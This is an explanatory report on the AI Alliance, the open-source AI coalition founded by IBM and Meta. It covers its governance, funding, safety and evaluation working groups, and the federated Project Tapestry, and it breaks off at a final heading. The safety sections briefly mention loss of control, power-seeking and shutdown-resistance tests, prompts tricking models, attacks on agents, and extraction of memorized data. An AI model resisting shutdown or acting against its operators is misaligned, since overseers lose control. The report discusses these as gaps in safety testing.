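# The AI Alliance, the open-source AI coalition founded by IBM and Meta

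## What is the AI Alliance, and who controls it?

The AI Alliance is an international coalition of companies, universities, research institutes and non-profits that promotes open-source artificial intelligence. IBM and Meta launched it on 5 December 2023 with more than 50 founding members and collaborators. It now has about 200 member organizations and works through two US non-profits, one for research and education and one for industry advocacy. Working groups of members build software, tests and data sets for AI. Since 2026 the Alliance has also run Project Tapestry, an attempt to train a shared model across countries.

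### Closed models, open weights and open-source AI

The AI model behind a chatbot consists mostly of parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that the developer sets by training the model on data. ChatGPT runs on closed models, which means that OpenAI keeps the weights on its own servers and everyone else uses the models through a website or a paid connection, on terms that OpenAI can change. When a developer releases open weights, others can download them, run the model on their own machines and adapt it. The term "open weights" applies under any licence, even if the developer doesn't publish the training data and code.

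"Open-source AI" is a stricter term. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, reserves it for systems that anyone may use, study, modify and share, and that come with the parts needed to do so. Meta's Llama 2, one of the best-known models of 2023, does not meet this definition. Anyone could download the weights, but Meta withheld the training data, and its licence required the largest companies to ask Meta's permission before using the model. The Alliance often uses "open source" loosely enough to include models like Llama 2.

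When the Alliance began, most of the leading models were closed. OpenAI, Google and Amazon withheld their models' weights, citing competition and safety, as Weiss reported in *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance* (2023). Darío Gil, then head of IBM's research lab, complained to Weiss that a year of public conversation about AI had centred on "a very small number of institutions", which he did not name.

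### The launch and the companies that stayed away

The AI Alliance set six objectives at its launch. Members would develop benchmarks (standard tests) and a catalogue of vetted safety tools. They would advance open foundation models (large general-purpose models that others adapt) in more languages and for the sciences. They would improve the software that AI chips depend on, support teaching and research, and inform policymakers about risks and "precision regulation". They would also start initiatives and hold events to encourage safe open development.

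The founding members included IBM, its subsidiary Red Hat, and Meta, along with older technology companies (Intel, Dell, Oracle and Sony), the chip makers AMD and Cerebras, and start-ups such as Hugging Face and Stability AI. A large share were universities, including Yale, Cornell, ETH Zurich, IIT Bombay and the University of Tokyo. NASA, the US National Science Foundation, the physics laboratory CERN, and non-profits such as the Linux Foundation were also founding members.

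OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were not among the founding members. Andy Thurai, an analyst whose comments appear in Constellation Research's *IBM, Meta form AI Alliance* (2023), listed them with about ten other missing firms and doubted that the coalition had much to add. Thurai pointed out that tools for measuring models already existed, including MLPerf and AI Fairness 360. This objection is weaker than it looks because Thurai was partly describing the members' own work. MLPerf comes from MLCommons, a founding member, and AI Fairness 360 comes from IBM. It was still fair to ask what the coalition would add to the work its members were already doing separately.

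A company's absence from the AI Alliance in 2023 no longer reliably shows where it stands on open weights. In July 2026, Nvidia and Microsoft joined Meta and 22 others in signing a public letter in defence of open-weight AI, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). IBM belongs to both the AI Alliance and the Open Secure AI Alliance, a separate body that Nvidia initiated the same month to build open defensive tools (Sweezy, 2026, *NVIDIA Rallies Major Tech Giants For Open Secure AI Alliance*; Kelley, 2026, *More than 30 companies form open-source AI alliance*).

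### What membership means

By June 2025, the AI Alliance (2025) counted more than 180 organizations. IBM's *AI Alliance Announces Expansion to Indonesia* (2026), a February press release, gives a figure of 195 in 29 countries. Stony Brook University's *The Next Era of the AI Alliance*, an invitation to a briefing that July, gives 205, also in 29 countries. Most of the growth therefore came in the alliance's first eighteen months.

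Joining commits an organization to fairly little. In AI Alliance's *What are the criteria for an organization to be considered for membership?*, the coalition asks applicants for open-source credentials, executive backing and a willingness to provide resources, which can be money, skilled people, software or computing power. It also looks for members who add to its diversity and influence. Members should take part in at least one working group or project and attend its meetings. But AI Alliance's *How are member organizations expected to contribute to the Alliance?* says contribution "can mean many things" and sets no minimum in hours, staff or money. The total of 205 counts a university that sends one researcher to meetings the same as a company that assigns a team of engineers.

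Individuals cannot be members, but anyone can sign up for a working group or contribute code. Organizations now need an invitation to apply, according to the AI Alliance's *Join our community* page in early December 2026.

### Two entities and their money

At the launch, Gil told Weiss that designing a governance structure might lead to an external non-profit. In June 2025 the Alliance incorporated as two non-profits, a research and education entity and a trade association. The first began as the Open AI Research and Education Lab and is now legally named AI Alliance Community, Inc. The second has gone by several names, including AI Open Technology and Advocacy Association, AI Alliance Innovation Association and Open Source AI Association. The simplest labels for them are "the Community" and "the Association".

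The two fall under different parts of US tax law. Section 501(c)(3) covers charitable, educational and scientific organizations. Donors can usually deduct their gifts, but the organization must keep lobbying to an insubstantial part of its work and stay out of election campaigns. Section 501(c)(6) covers associations that promote the common business interests of their members. These may lobby without that limit, but the AI Alliance tells donors that gifts to its Association are not deductible. Companies also cannot deduct the share of their dues that pays for lobbying.

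The split lets one coalition take charitable money for research and company money for a policy campaign. In practice the two halves overlap, since paying members of the Association automatically belong to the Community, and the same people run marketing, communications and finance for both. The Association's job is also wider than lobbying, as the AI Alliance says it can raise funds for open-source projects such as Tapestry.

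Sources conflict on the Community's tax status. The June 2025 announcement described it as "a registered 501(c)(3) organization", and the AI Alliance (2026) again called it a 501(c)(3) in its May 2026 privacy policy. But in late November 2026, the footer of the AI Alliance's *Blogs* page listed the application for recognition as still pending with the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority. New charities commonly operate while they wait, and recognition can apply retroactively to the date of formation, so the delay is no sign of wrongdoing. Still, the earlier wording looks premature, and donors cannot yet be sure their gifts are deductible.

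The Community charges no fee, but the Association does, and its membership tiers changed during 2026. The AI Alliance had earlier published a price for each tier, but in July the Association's page listed new tiers without prices.

| Schedule | Tier | Annual dues | What the member gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Anchor (by invitation) | $75,000 | Program steering committee seat, leadership of a working group, keynote slot at one event, four opinion pieces a year |
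| January 2026 | Large company (1,000 or more staff) or major supporter | $50,000 | All working groups, early access to research, events, two opinion pieces |
| January 2026 | Medium company (100–999) or supporter | $15,000 | As above, with one opinion piece |
| January 2026 | Small company (1–99) | $1,250 | Working groups, early access to research, events |
| July 2026 | Platinum | No price given | Policy steering committee seat, anchor sponsorship, supported projects, working group leads |
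| July 2026 | Gold | No price given | Vote for the policy committee, event sponsorship, a supported project, working group leads |
| July 2026 | Silver (more than 100 people) | No price given | Working groups, publicity, publishing, events |
| July 2026 | Start-ups, small businesses, industry-aligned non-profits | No price given | Same as Silver |

Under the July tiers, influence over policy depends on what a member pays. Platinum members sit on the policy committee, Gold members vote in its elections, and the baseline benefits of the other tiers include neither. Trade associations often work this way, but it means that the Association speaks first for its largest contributors when it addresses lawmakers. A university that belongs only to the free Community has no vote in those elections.

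The Association's page also lists targets for a 2026 campaign for both entities: more than $100 million for open data, models and agents, 10,000 GPU-years of donated computing (one GPU-year is a year's use of one AI chip), 500 organizations and 10,000 contributors. The page gives no figure for money raised. Dues alone could not come close to $100 million, since even if all 205 members had paid the old top rate of $75,000, the total would have been about $15 million a year. The target is separate from the roughly $100 million over five years that Gil mentioned in 2023, which was IBM's own commitment to AI research at universities.

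### Who sits on the boards

IBM and Meta were supposed to co-chair the boards of both entities. Anthony Annunziata, IBM's director of AI open innovation, would represent IBM, and the June 2025 announcement did not name Meta's representative. The other directors came from smaller organizations: the data company BrightQuery, the web archive Common Crawl, MLCommons, the industrial AI start-up Aitomatic and the software company ServiceNow, with a further seat for ETH Zurich. A separate steering committee of 20 member organizations would continue to oversee the projects.

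In April 2026, ten months later, the AI Alliance's *Leadership* page still listed both Meta seats as "to be announced". By mid-June, when the AI Alliance listed its directors again, the Meta seats were gone. The later rows of the table come from the 15 August and 29 November versions of the *Leadership* page.

| Date | Community board | Association board |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Annunziata (IBM) and a Meta representative, co-chairs; Jose Plehn (BrightQuery); Greg Lindahl (Common Crawl); Rebecca Weiss (MLCommons); an ETH Zurich representative | Annunziata and a Meta representative, co-chairs; Christopher Nguyen (Aitomatic); Sean Hughes (ServiceNow) |
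| April 2026 | Annunziata, Rebecca Weiss, Plehn, Lindahl; Meta and ETH Zurich "to be announced" | Annunziata, Hughes, Nguyen; Meta "to be announced" |
| June 2026 | Annunziata, Rebecca Weiss, Plehn, Lindahl, Nguyen | Annunziata, Nguyen, Plehn |
| August 2026 | Annunziata (chair), Nguyen, Yann LeCun, Rebecca Weiss, Lindahl, Plehn | Annunziata |
| November 2026 | Nguyen, LeCun, Rebecca Weiss, Lindahl, Plehn | No one named |

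LeCun, a Turing Award winner and the Alliance's chief science advisor, is the closest link to Meta in the later lists, but by then he had left the company to co-found a start-up, AMI Labs. Meta remained a member, and the Association still displayed its name right after IBM's in July 2026.

In August, then, Annunziata, an IBM employee, chaired one entity and was the only named director of the other. Three and a half months later, his name was missing from both lists. The Alliance gives no reason on the page, and no public explanation has turned up. The change could reflect a resignation, a reshuffle or an unfinished edit to the website. IBM is still involved in the organization, since the Alliance's lead for Europe, Agata Ferretti, works from IBM Research in Zurich.

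Based on public information, IBM held the strongest position until at least mid-August 2026. None of the five directors now listed for the Community represents IBM or Meta. At the end of November, the leadership page did not make clear who was in charge of the Association, the half of the Alliance that collects dues and lobbies.

### Do the founders' businesses explain it?

A good deal of evidence supports the suspicion that the Alliance serves the companies that set it up. Weiss described the launch as an apparent attempt to challenge the dominance of OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon. The AI Conference's biography *Anthony Annunziata* credits the IBM manager both with leading the Alliance's creation and with moving IBM's product strategy onto open technologies.

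IBM makes its own models, the Granite family, but SiliconANGLE (2026) described it as an integrator, a company that fits other firms' models into its customers' businesses. An integrator gains when good models are cheap and easy to swap. But IBM's partners include OpenAI and Anthropic, so it has no obvious interest in seeing closed models fail.

Meta, by contrast, made most of its money from advertising in 2023, so giving Llama away cost it few sales. Free weights also attracted outside developers who improved the tools around its models, and made it harder for rivals to charge high prices for theirs. Some of the other founders had similar reasons. AMD, Intel and Cerebras compete with Nvidia, and would benefit from better software for a wider range of chips, which was one of the six launch objectives.

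Members reply that openness benefits everyone else too. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued at the launch that it lets more people use AI, build products and work on safety, and that shared tools would help "whether models are shared openly or not". *Global AI Alliance Aims to Accelerate Responsible and Transparent AI Innovation* (Shein, 2023) reports a more specific argument from Ion Stoica, co-founder of the software company Anyscale, that outsiders can inspect an open model and certify it through a public process, which they cannot do with a proprietary one. Stoica has a commercial interest in the matter, since Anyscale sells a platform for AI applications, but his argument does not depend on who makes it. Universities with no model to sell had their own reasons for joining. IIT Bombay, for instance, wanted speech and language models for more languages and dialects.

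Both accounts can be true at once, but they diverge when a company's interests change, as Meta's have. Meta kept early models in its Muse series, the successor to Llama, closed. In August 2026 it announced that it would open one of them, Muse Spark 1.2, and it released the weights in October, as PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms. The model, which Meta renamed Muse Spark Open, has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta ranked it above every other American model with downloadable weights.

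According to AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026), Meta acknowledged that Spark Open fell short of Muse Wonder, released three days earlier, and attached licence terms to Spark Open's weights. If Spark Open was the most capable American open-weight model, then the weights of the stronger Wonder were not available. Meta now appears to decide model by model whether to release weights, withholding those of its strongest model and releasing those of a slightly weaker one. The Alliance's membership criteria include a record of open-source contributions, but they do not oblige a member to release any particular model.

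## What have its working groups made for testing and trusting AI?

Member organizations staff the AI Alliance's working groups with their own people. At the launch, the founders planned a group for each topic they listed, plus a technical oversight committee to set common standards, according to Datanami's *The IBM Meta AI Alliance Promotes Safe and Open AI Progress* (2023). The AI Alliance started its first two groups in early 2024, one on safety tools and one on policy advocacy.

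### How an idea becomes a project

Groups form around whatever members want to work on. In its March 2024 slides, *NASA SMD Workshop*, the AI Alliance told prospective members that they would start or join projects "based solely on their interest and priorities". Employees of member organizations lead the groups. For example, staff from ServiceNow, Aitomatic and IBM led the one on models and data, according to the AI Alliance's *Open Foundation Models and Data*.

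The AI Alliance defines a project as organized work with clear goals, governance and openly accessible results, which can be anything from a data set to a policy paper. Anyone can propose one through an online form. Contributors can then either hand the project over, making it a Core project that the Alliance owns and manages, or keep it as a Supported project and get help from other members. Both kinds must carry permissive licences and accept new contributors, but the Alliance promises not to impose "inflexible requirements for IP transfer and rule by committee".

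On its November 2026 projects page, the AI Alliance describes Llama Stack and Dana without naming their developers, so a reader could easily take them for the coalition's own products. Meta created Llama Stack, a set of standard building blocks for AI applications. Alliance members have contributed code to it, and the Alliance has written example applications that use it. Aitomatic is the principal developer of Dana, a framework for building AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks in several steps), and the Alliance credited Aitomatic in a July 2025 project list.

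All five example projects in the March 2024 slides came from Meta or IBM, one of them jointly with NASA. They were useful, but most would probably have existed without the Alliance. SemiKong, a language model for the semiconductor industry, is a better example of joint work because Aitomatic, Tokyo Electron, FPT Software and the Alliance developed it together.

### From six focus areas to three groups

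The AI Alliance's *Focus areas* keeps five of the coalition's six launch objectives as focus areas, merges the sixth, on initiatives and events, into open models, and adds an area for developer tools. An undated AI Alliance page instead lists four groups, one of which covers both education and advocacy. By November 2026 there were three groups: the Open Agent Hub, Open Data and Models, and Safety and Governance.

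The agent hub now includes most of the developer tools, and what remains of the hardware work is a guide there to the software for different AI chips. Project Tapestry, the shared training effort, is grouped with data and models. Safety and Governance now includes the advocacy work and a catalogue of resources for teachers. This puts the group that tests AI systems under the same heading as the campaign for "open regulatory environments", and the two could conflict if a test revealed a reason to restrict open models.

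### The trust and safety group

Joe Spisak of Meta and Dean Wampler of IBM led the safety group, which met for half an hour every two weeks, according to the AI Alliance's *Trust & Safety Working Group*. Wampler has since become the Alliance's head of technology. In 2024, the group set out to publish guidance, improve tests for problems such as leaked personal data, and establish "a definitive set of benchmarking capabilities" for models and applications.

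Its survey of Alliance members at the end of 2024 helps explain what it built. *The State of Open Source AI Trust and Safety*, by Spisak, Greco and colleagues, reports 110 responses, about half of them from people at large companies. Respondents rated the importance of safety to their applications at around 8 out of 10 and gave legal exposure as the main reason. They did not trust existing benchmarks, and better safety tests were their top request. Two-thirds had not come across a use of AI that was too risky to deploy.

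That last figure reflects the products these members were building, mostly chatbots, coding assistants and summarizers, and isn't an estimate of how dangerous AI is. The sample also came from a coalition formed to promote open models, and seven of the survey's eleven contributors worked for Meta, IBM or IBM's subsidiary Red Hat.

### The guidance

The AI Alliance's *AI Trust and Safety User Guide* is an introduction for engineers, product managers and executives. Much of it summarizes other organizations' frameworks, including those of Meta, the Mozilla Foundation, MLCommons and NIST, the US standards agency. It mostly names risks that could embarrass a company or cost it money: biased or hateful output, false statements, unethical advice, leaks of proprietary data, and prompts written to trick a model into misbehaving.

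The guide recommends checking a model against benchmarks before release, then screening prompts and answers while the product runs, but it supplies no tests of its own. The AI Alliance's *Introduction to Trust and Safety* says the group relies heavily on such filters because methods for designing safety into a model "are in their infancy", and even careful filtering of the training data will not stop a model from producing hate speech. The coalition's *Ranking AI Safety Priorities by Domain* describes a related project that asks specialists in fields such as healthcare and finance which risks to tackle first.

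### Evaluation is for everyone

The second output is meant to help developers find and run the right tests. It is part of a wider programme that the coalition announced at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. The AI Alliance's *Announcing the Trust and Safety Evaluations Initiative (TSEI)* describes four planned parts: a taxonomy of tests, software to run each test, leaderboards comparing open models, and a "reference stack" that packages popular testing tools.

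In September 2025, the AI Alliance still called the taxonomy a "very rough and incomplete draft". It lists more than a hundred existing tests, most of them for language, reasoning and general knowledge. The section on ethics and bias includes CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, which test for social stereotypes, and RealToxicityPrompts, which measures how often a model produces toxic text.

Other researchers wrote these tests. The Alliance adds a way to sort and run them, which would help with the distrust its survey found if the sorting were reliable. But some of the descriptions are wrong. The draft describes GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as a test of "general public question answering", apparently a guess from the initials.

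### Achieving Confidence in Enterprise AI Applications

The third output, now called *Testing Generative AI Agent Applications*, is the most original of the three. Ordinary software usually gives the same output for the same input, so a developer can write a test that either passes or fails. The project teaches developers to handle language models, which may answer the same question differently each time. It addresses the risk that an application fails to do its job, or stops doing it after an update.

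In *AI Testing Lightning Talk*, Wampler (2026) gave two lessons from the work. The first is to restore determinism wherever possible. For instance, if a chatbot only needs to recognize a request for a repeat prescription, ordinary code can handle the rest. The second is to write "unit benchmarks", small sets of questions and expected answers that each test one behaviour. For the healthcare chatbot that the guide uses as its running example, a developer picks a behaviour, generates sample messages for it, and scores the replies, sometimes with a stronger model as the judge.

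It is still hard to decide from a score whether an AI system meets a requirement. For example, a clinic might require its chatbot to recognize at least 95% of prescription requests. If the chatbot gets 95 of 100 different test messages right, it seems to meet the requirement exactly, but it might get 91 or 98 right on another 100.

A 95% Wilson interval is one way to show how much room for luck there is. If p̂ is the observed pass rate and n the number of trials, the interval contains every true rate p for which

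|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 95 passes in 100 trials, the interval runs from about 89% to 98%. The chatbot could be missing one request in ten, so the test doesn't establish whether it meets the clinic's requirement. To push the bottom of the interval above 95%, the chatbot would need to pass all 100 trials, or at least 964 out of 1,000. These figures hold only if the trials are independent and the messages resemble what patients write.

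The Alliance's guide did not yet cover this in March 2026, when its statistics chapter, *Statistical Tests*, was mostly a to-do list. *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, from Singapore's technology regulator, the IMDA, goes further and includes advice on which scores are good enough and how much testing different situations need.

### The Open Trusted Data Initiative

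The data group works on an earlier stage, the data developers use to build models. Many training sets have what the coalition calls "murky" origins, so developers cannot be sure that they contain no private or copyrighted text. The AI Alliance's *Contribute to the Future of AI with Open, Trusted Data!* notes that even models released for open use rarely come with their training data.

The initiative asks whoever maintains a data set to fill in a standard record. It covers the licence, the provenance (where the data came from and what has happened to it since) and the governance (how the maintainer makes sure that the first two are correct). The AI Alliance's *OTDI Overview* requires the licence to cover every item in the set. The maintainer puts the record in a dataset card, which is the data's description page on the Hugging Face website, or in Croissant, a format that search tools can read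 automatically. The AI Alliance published the first draft of the specification with *Answering the Questions*, in which it also promised software to check the claims. Those checks are important because a maintainer can fill in a licence field without owning the rights to everything in the set.

The AI Alliance's *Open Trusted Data Catalog*, a collection on Hugging Face, is still small, with 38 items, and is labelled "WIP", for work in progress. The coalition's *Open Trusted Wikimedia Datasets* describes additions to the initiative that it prepared with the Wikimedia Foundation, including structured versions of the English and French Wikipedias and data from Wikidata. The AI Alliance also names eleven members that contribute to the initiative, including Common Crawl, Sony, Salesforce and Cornell, on an undated page that lists the names of the steering committee and maintainers as "coming soon".

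### Is anyone using these tools?

The public evidence is thin. All of these projects are on GitHub, where users can bookmark a project with a star or make their own copy, called a fork. The figures below come from the Alliance's GitHub page and two listings on Good First Issue, a site for volunteer programmers: *The-AI-Alliance repositories* and *The-AI-Alliance/trust-safety-user-guide*.

| Project | Stars | Forks | Latest recorded change |
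|---|---|---|---|
| AI Trust and Safety User Guide | 14 | 4 | 1 December 2025 |
| Evaluation stack, benchmarks and leaderboards | 18 | 3 | 29 June 2026 |
| Testing Generative AI Agent Applications | 6 | 3 | 5 March 2026 |
| Open Trusted Data Initiative | 16 | 7 | 1 July 2026 |

GitHub stars are a poor measure of readership, since people can read a guide without starring it. But the Alliance's own agent tools have more stars. AllyCat, which lets users ask questions about a website's content, had 78 stars and 39 forks in March 2026. The dates show that people were still maintaining the evaluation and data projects last summer.

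No named company or public body has turned up as a user of the guide or either testing project. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology, said when it joined the Alliance that it looked forward to working with the data and safety groups, but this does not show that it has used their work. The Alliance also seems to have turned its attention to other topics. As of late November 2026, none of its five latest blog posts was about safety testing, and most were about Tapestry or sovereign AI.

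### Reliable products and dangerous ones

An obvious criticism is that this work makes products more reliable but does little about the gravest risks. These include severe misuse, such as a model helping someone build a weapon, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it.

The published lists largely support this. The draft taxonomy has no category for severe misuse or loss of control. It includes WMDP, a benchmark of questions about knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks, but lists it under reading comprehension and describes it as "document processing". Another entry, "model_written_evals", shares its name with a collection that Anthropic published in 2022, which includes questions that test whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down. The taxonomy describes this entry as a check on "coherence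 and relevance", so a developer looking for tests of either risk would miss both entries.

The Alliance points to better material on misuse. One chapter of its guide, AI Alliance's *MLCommons AILuminate*, introduces a test suite whose twelve hazard categories include indiscriminate weapons and child sexual exploitation. The members' survey recommends CyberSecEval 3, which tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. The July 2025 project list includes DoomArena, which simulates attacks on AI agents. The Alliance deserves some credit for these, though AILuminate belongs to MLCommons. It offers much less on loss of control. DoomArena, for example, tests how agents respond to outside attacks but not whether they cause trouble unprompted.

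The AI Alliance's guide says it will "primarily focus on safety related to known harms", though most of the same concepts could serve broader definitions of safety. *Trust and Safety Evaluation Projects* describes the group's current focus as "developer testing". These priorities are sensible for a bank that runs a customer chatbot.

The filters that the guide recommends are a worse fit for a coalition that promotes open weights. They protect people who use a company's product, but someone who downloads the model can run it without them. The AI Alliance's *Evaluation of Generative AI* gives the lack of a shared place to test open models for "a growing number of potential harms" as a key reason for the coalition's existence. The coalition has yet to build one for severe misuse and loss of control. Some members had noticed the gap by the end of 2024, when they listed autonomous agents and systemic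 risk among the topics the survey had left out.

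## Can its members train a shared model without pooling their data?

They can on a small scale. By September 2026, sites in India, Australia and the United States had trained shared models by exchanging weights without moving their training data. This was the first test of Project Tapestry, which the AI Alliance (2026) launched on 8 April with Yann LeCun as Chief Science Advisor. The project aims to build a general-purpose model as capable as the best in the world, but there is little evidence so far that this way of training can produce one.

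### Why build a shared model?

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but its developer has already chosen the training data and the design. "Most of the world downloads the result. Almost no one shapes the process," LeCun says on the main page of the AI Alliance's Project Tapestry. A country that wants more say can train its own model, but few have enough chips, money, data and specialists to make a good one.

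Tapestry's backers want sovereign AI, which a country or institution can control, adapt and run under its own laws and with its own data. *Project Tapestry* (2026), an April event page from the AI Alliance, lists three layers of sovereignty. The national layer is control over data and infrastructure, the cultural layer is the freedom to tune a model to local values, and the industrial layer is the freedom to build specialized versions for fields such as medicine or law.

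Part of the worry is that a foreign supplier can cut off access. The AI Alliance's *The week AI sovereignty became an engineering discipline* describes a June meeting where Kaushik Bhatta, who manages the coalition's partnerships, pointed to a recent suspension of access to the AI model Fable.

The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*, an account of a planning meeting of about 30 people in Paris that May, concludes that there is "no meaningful sovereignty without frontier performance". It argues that even if a country controls its own model, people will keep using the leading models if the sovereign one is much weaker, and the country will still depend on foreign developers.

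This is convincing for general chatbots, since users can switch easily. It is less convincing for a hospital or ministry, which chooses the software its staff use and may need a model for only a few tasks. Such an institution could also download a strong open-weight model and adapt it. It would control its own copy but have no say over the next version, or over whether the developer released one.

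Christopher Nguyen, Tapestry's chief architect and the head of Aitomatic, designed the project with that last risk in mind. In Paris, he said that "you can't participate and then have things yanked from you" because somebody changed their strategy. Meta showed that the risk is real when it kept its early Muse models closed after years of releasing Llama.

In the World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026), Samira Gazzane argues instead that countries seeking sovereignty do better to manage their dependencies than to build every layer of AI themselves. Tapestry partly fits this advice, since its members would depend on one another.

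### The training loop

Phone makers already use a related technique called federated learning. In the example that Wampler (2026) gives in *Consortium Training*, millions of phones improve a face-recognition model using their owners' photos and send back only the changes to the model. Tapestry would use tens of large computing sites instead, plus one central node. A round has four steps:

1. The central node sends every site the current shared model.
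2. Each site trains the whole model on its own data for hundreds or thousands of steps.
3. Each site returns a weight update, which is the difference between its trained model and the one it received.
4. The central node reviews the updates, merges them and sends out the new shared model.

Each site can also tune a private version, which it owns and does not have to send back.

The standard rule for merging updates is

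θ_new = θ + η Σ p_i(θ_i − θ)

Here θ is the shared model's parameters at the start of the round, and θ_i is the parameters at site i after local training, so θ_i − θ is that site's weight update. The share p_i sets how much site i counts, and the shares sum to 1. The outer learning rate η sets how far the shared model's parameters move from θ to reach θ_new.

In an invented example, a model has a single parameter that starts at 1.00. Local training moves it to 1.20 at one site and 0.90 at another, so the updates are +0.20 and −0.10. If the sites have equal shares and η = 1, the merged value is 1.00 + 0.5 × 0.20 − 0.5 × 0.10 = 1.05.

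Giving the first site a share of three-quarters would change the result to 1.125, so the shares affect how much each site's data shapes the model. Shares based on the amount of data would favour India over a small country, while equal shares would let a site with poor data count as much as one with good data. The AI Alliance's open questions include how to set the shares, how often to merge and who decides.

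Tapestry's method builds on DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. DiLoCo adds a second optimizer, a procedure for adjusting weights. The inner optimizer runs at each site after every training step, and the outer one runs only when the sites merge. The outer optimizer carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds, so the model moves faster in directions on which the sites keep agreeing. In simplified form:

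v_new = μv + Σ p_i(θ_i − θ)

θ_new = θ + ηv_new

Here v is the movement accumulated so far, and μ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of it that carries over. If v was 0.10 in the example above and μ is 0.9, then v_new is 0.09 + 0.05 = 0.14, and the merged value is 1.14 instead of 1.05.

Training over the internet is practical because the sites merge their models infrequently. At two bytes per parameter, a model the size of Meta's Muse Spark Open (816 billion parameters) takes up about 1.6 terabytes. Sending one copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 22 minutes. A site could do that a few times a day, but not after every training step.

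Whoever runs the central node will have a good deal of power, especially since the AI Alliance said in June that it would develop the base model centrally. In Paris, Wampler proposed safeguards from open-source software: maintainers would review each update, keep a history of versions and roll back any update that proved harmful. Rolling back is difficult once other sites have trained on the merged model, because their later updates partly reflect the bad one, and subtracting the bad update does not remove its influence on them.

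### Can private data still leak?

Keeping data local does not guarantee privacy, because a model can memorize what it trained on. If a hospital's records contain an unusual passage, the model may learn it word for word, and a user may later get the model to repeat it without breaking into the hospital's systems. Sharing the model adds to this risk because every participant receives a copy. At the June meeting, Wampler named memorization as one of the hard problems, along with uneven hardware and the merging itself.

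The updates can also leak training data. In 2019, Zhu and colleagues reconstructed training examples from gradients, the corrections a model computes at each training step. The AI Alliance (2026) cites this work in a reference document on training methods and argues that weight updates are safer because each combines many steps, which leaves less trace of any one example. That is plausible, but the Alliance claims only that the risk is lower.

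Differential privacy offers a firmer guarantee. During training, the site caps how much any one example can change the model and adds random noise. The noise usually makes the model less accurate, and a cap on single examples gives little protection to a fact that appears in thousands of them. Secure aggregation, another option, uses cryptography to show the central node only the combined update. But Wampler proposed that reviewers be able to inspect and reject a single site's contribution, which secure aggregation would prevent. The project would have to choose between secure aggregation and this kind of review, or find a compromise.

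The AI Alliance assigns all this to a provisional working group on security and privacy, according to its *Project Tapestry* technical site. Partners can also choose to contribute some of their data to a central collection for training the base model.

### What did the first test find?

The Alliance completed its first test, Milestone Zero, on 1 September 2026. The Alliance lists four sites for the test: BharatGen, Monash University, Sydney and Virginia. BharatGen, a publicly funded Indian AI developer, and Monash, in Australia, are separate organizations. The project page gives only locations for the other two. Cloud companies rent out computers in both places, so those sites may have been rented machines rather than additional partners.

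The most important finding is that halving the number of merges, with the total amount of training held constant, made the result about a third worse. The Alliance's summary gives neither the model sizes nor the measure behind this figure. The measure matters because a model whose prediction error rose by a third would be badly damaged, but one that gained a third less from its training might still be useful.

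Either way, the result complicates a method that relies on infrequent merging. Training on different data moves each site's weights in a different direction, and the longer the sites train between merges, the less likely an average of their models is to work well. Tapestry's sites would differ more than most because they are included for their differences in language and culture.

Unequal hardware caused a second problem. The Indian site had more chips and a faster network than the Australian one, so it finished its data first and merged only a couple of the Australian site's updates. Its final model therefore reflected little of that site's training. When a site dropped offline, the others kept training with the latest update they had. This makes the system robust to dropouts, but it also lets a fast site run ahead of the rest.

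Milestone Zero showed that organizations in different countries can run this loop. The Alliance's headline findings don't show whether the shared model beat what each site could have trained alone, or how far it fell short of a model trained on all the data in one place, which would be more useful to know.

### Can training change a model's culture?

The Alliance reported that further training on text about a culture changed how a model answered surveys about values, but did not significantly change how it behaved in open-ended use.

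This closely matches an experiment in the project's code repository, which a contributor with the username jneums (2026) documented in *Cultural-CPT validation harness + Egypt/Arabic pilot*. The two are probably the same, but this is unconfirmed because the Alliance's summary does not identify the experiment.

In the main runs, jneums trained copies of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter open-weight model from Alibaba, on two sets of Arabic Wikipedia articles. One set covered subjects such as religion, law and family, and the other neutral subjects such as weather and mathematics. If the first set moved the model closer to Egyptian values than the second did, the cause would be the content and not just the language.

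jneums measured each copy's values by asking it ten questions based on the World Values Survey, about subjects such as religion, abortion and trust. The answers place the copy on a map with two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression values. jneums tested behaviour by having the model write what it would do in various situations, and a program matched each reply to the nearest of several options.

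The conditions for success were set in advance. The model had to move at least 0.05 towards Egypt, on axes that run from about −1 to 1, and the cultural text had to beat the neutral text by at least two standard deviations. The model also had to keep its general knowledge and keep refusing harmful requests.

| Run | Version of Qwen3-4B | Samples of text | Lead of cultural over neutral text | Lead in standard deviations |
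|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Instruct (trained to follow instructions) | One | +0.080 | 7.26 |
| 6 | Instruct | One, newly collected | −0.008 | −0.29 |
| 7 | Instruct | Four | +0.040 | 0.91 |
| 11 | Base (before that training) | Four | +0.051 | 3.0 |

The effect in run 5 disappeared with a new set of articles. Repeating the training on a single set had made the result seem far more certain than it was, so jneums began to vary the articles too. In run 11, the base model passed the comparison with neutral text but moved only 0.039 towards Egypt, so the experiment as a whole still failed.

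The evidence on behaviour is mixed. Run 5 showed no shift, but a later run on the base model, which used only one set of articles, showed a shift of 0.067 towards Egypt. Telling the model to answer as an Egyptian, which takes far less computing, worked better than training in several runs and about as well in some of the later ones. The training sets were tiny, at under a million tokens (word fragments), so these results don't rule out a larger effect from a national archive. But they don't yet support the idea that local data will give a model local values.

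### Could the coalition reach the frontier?

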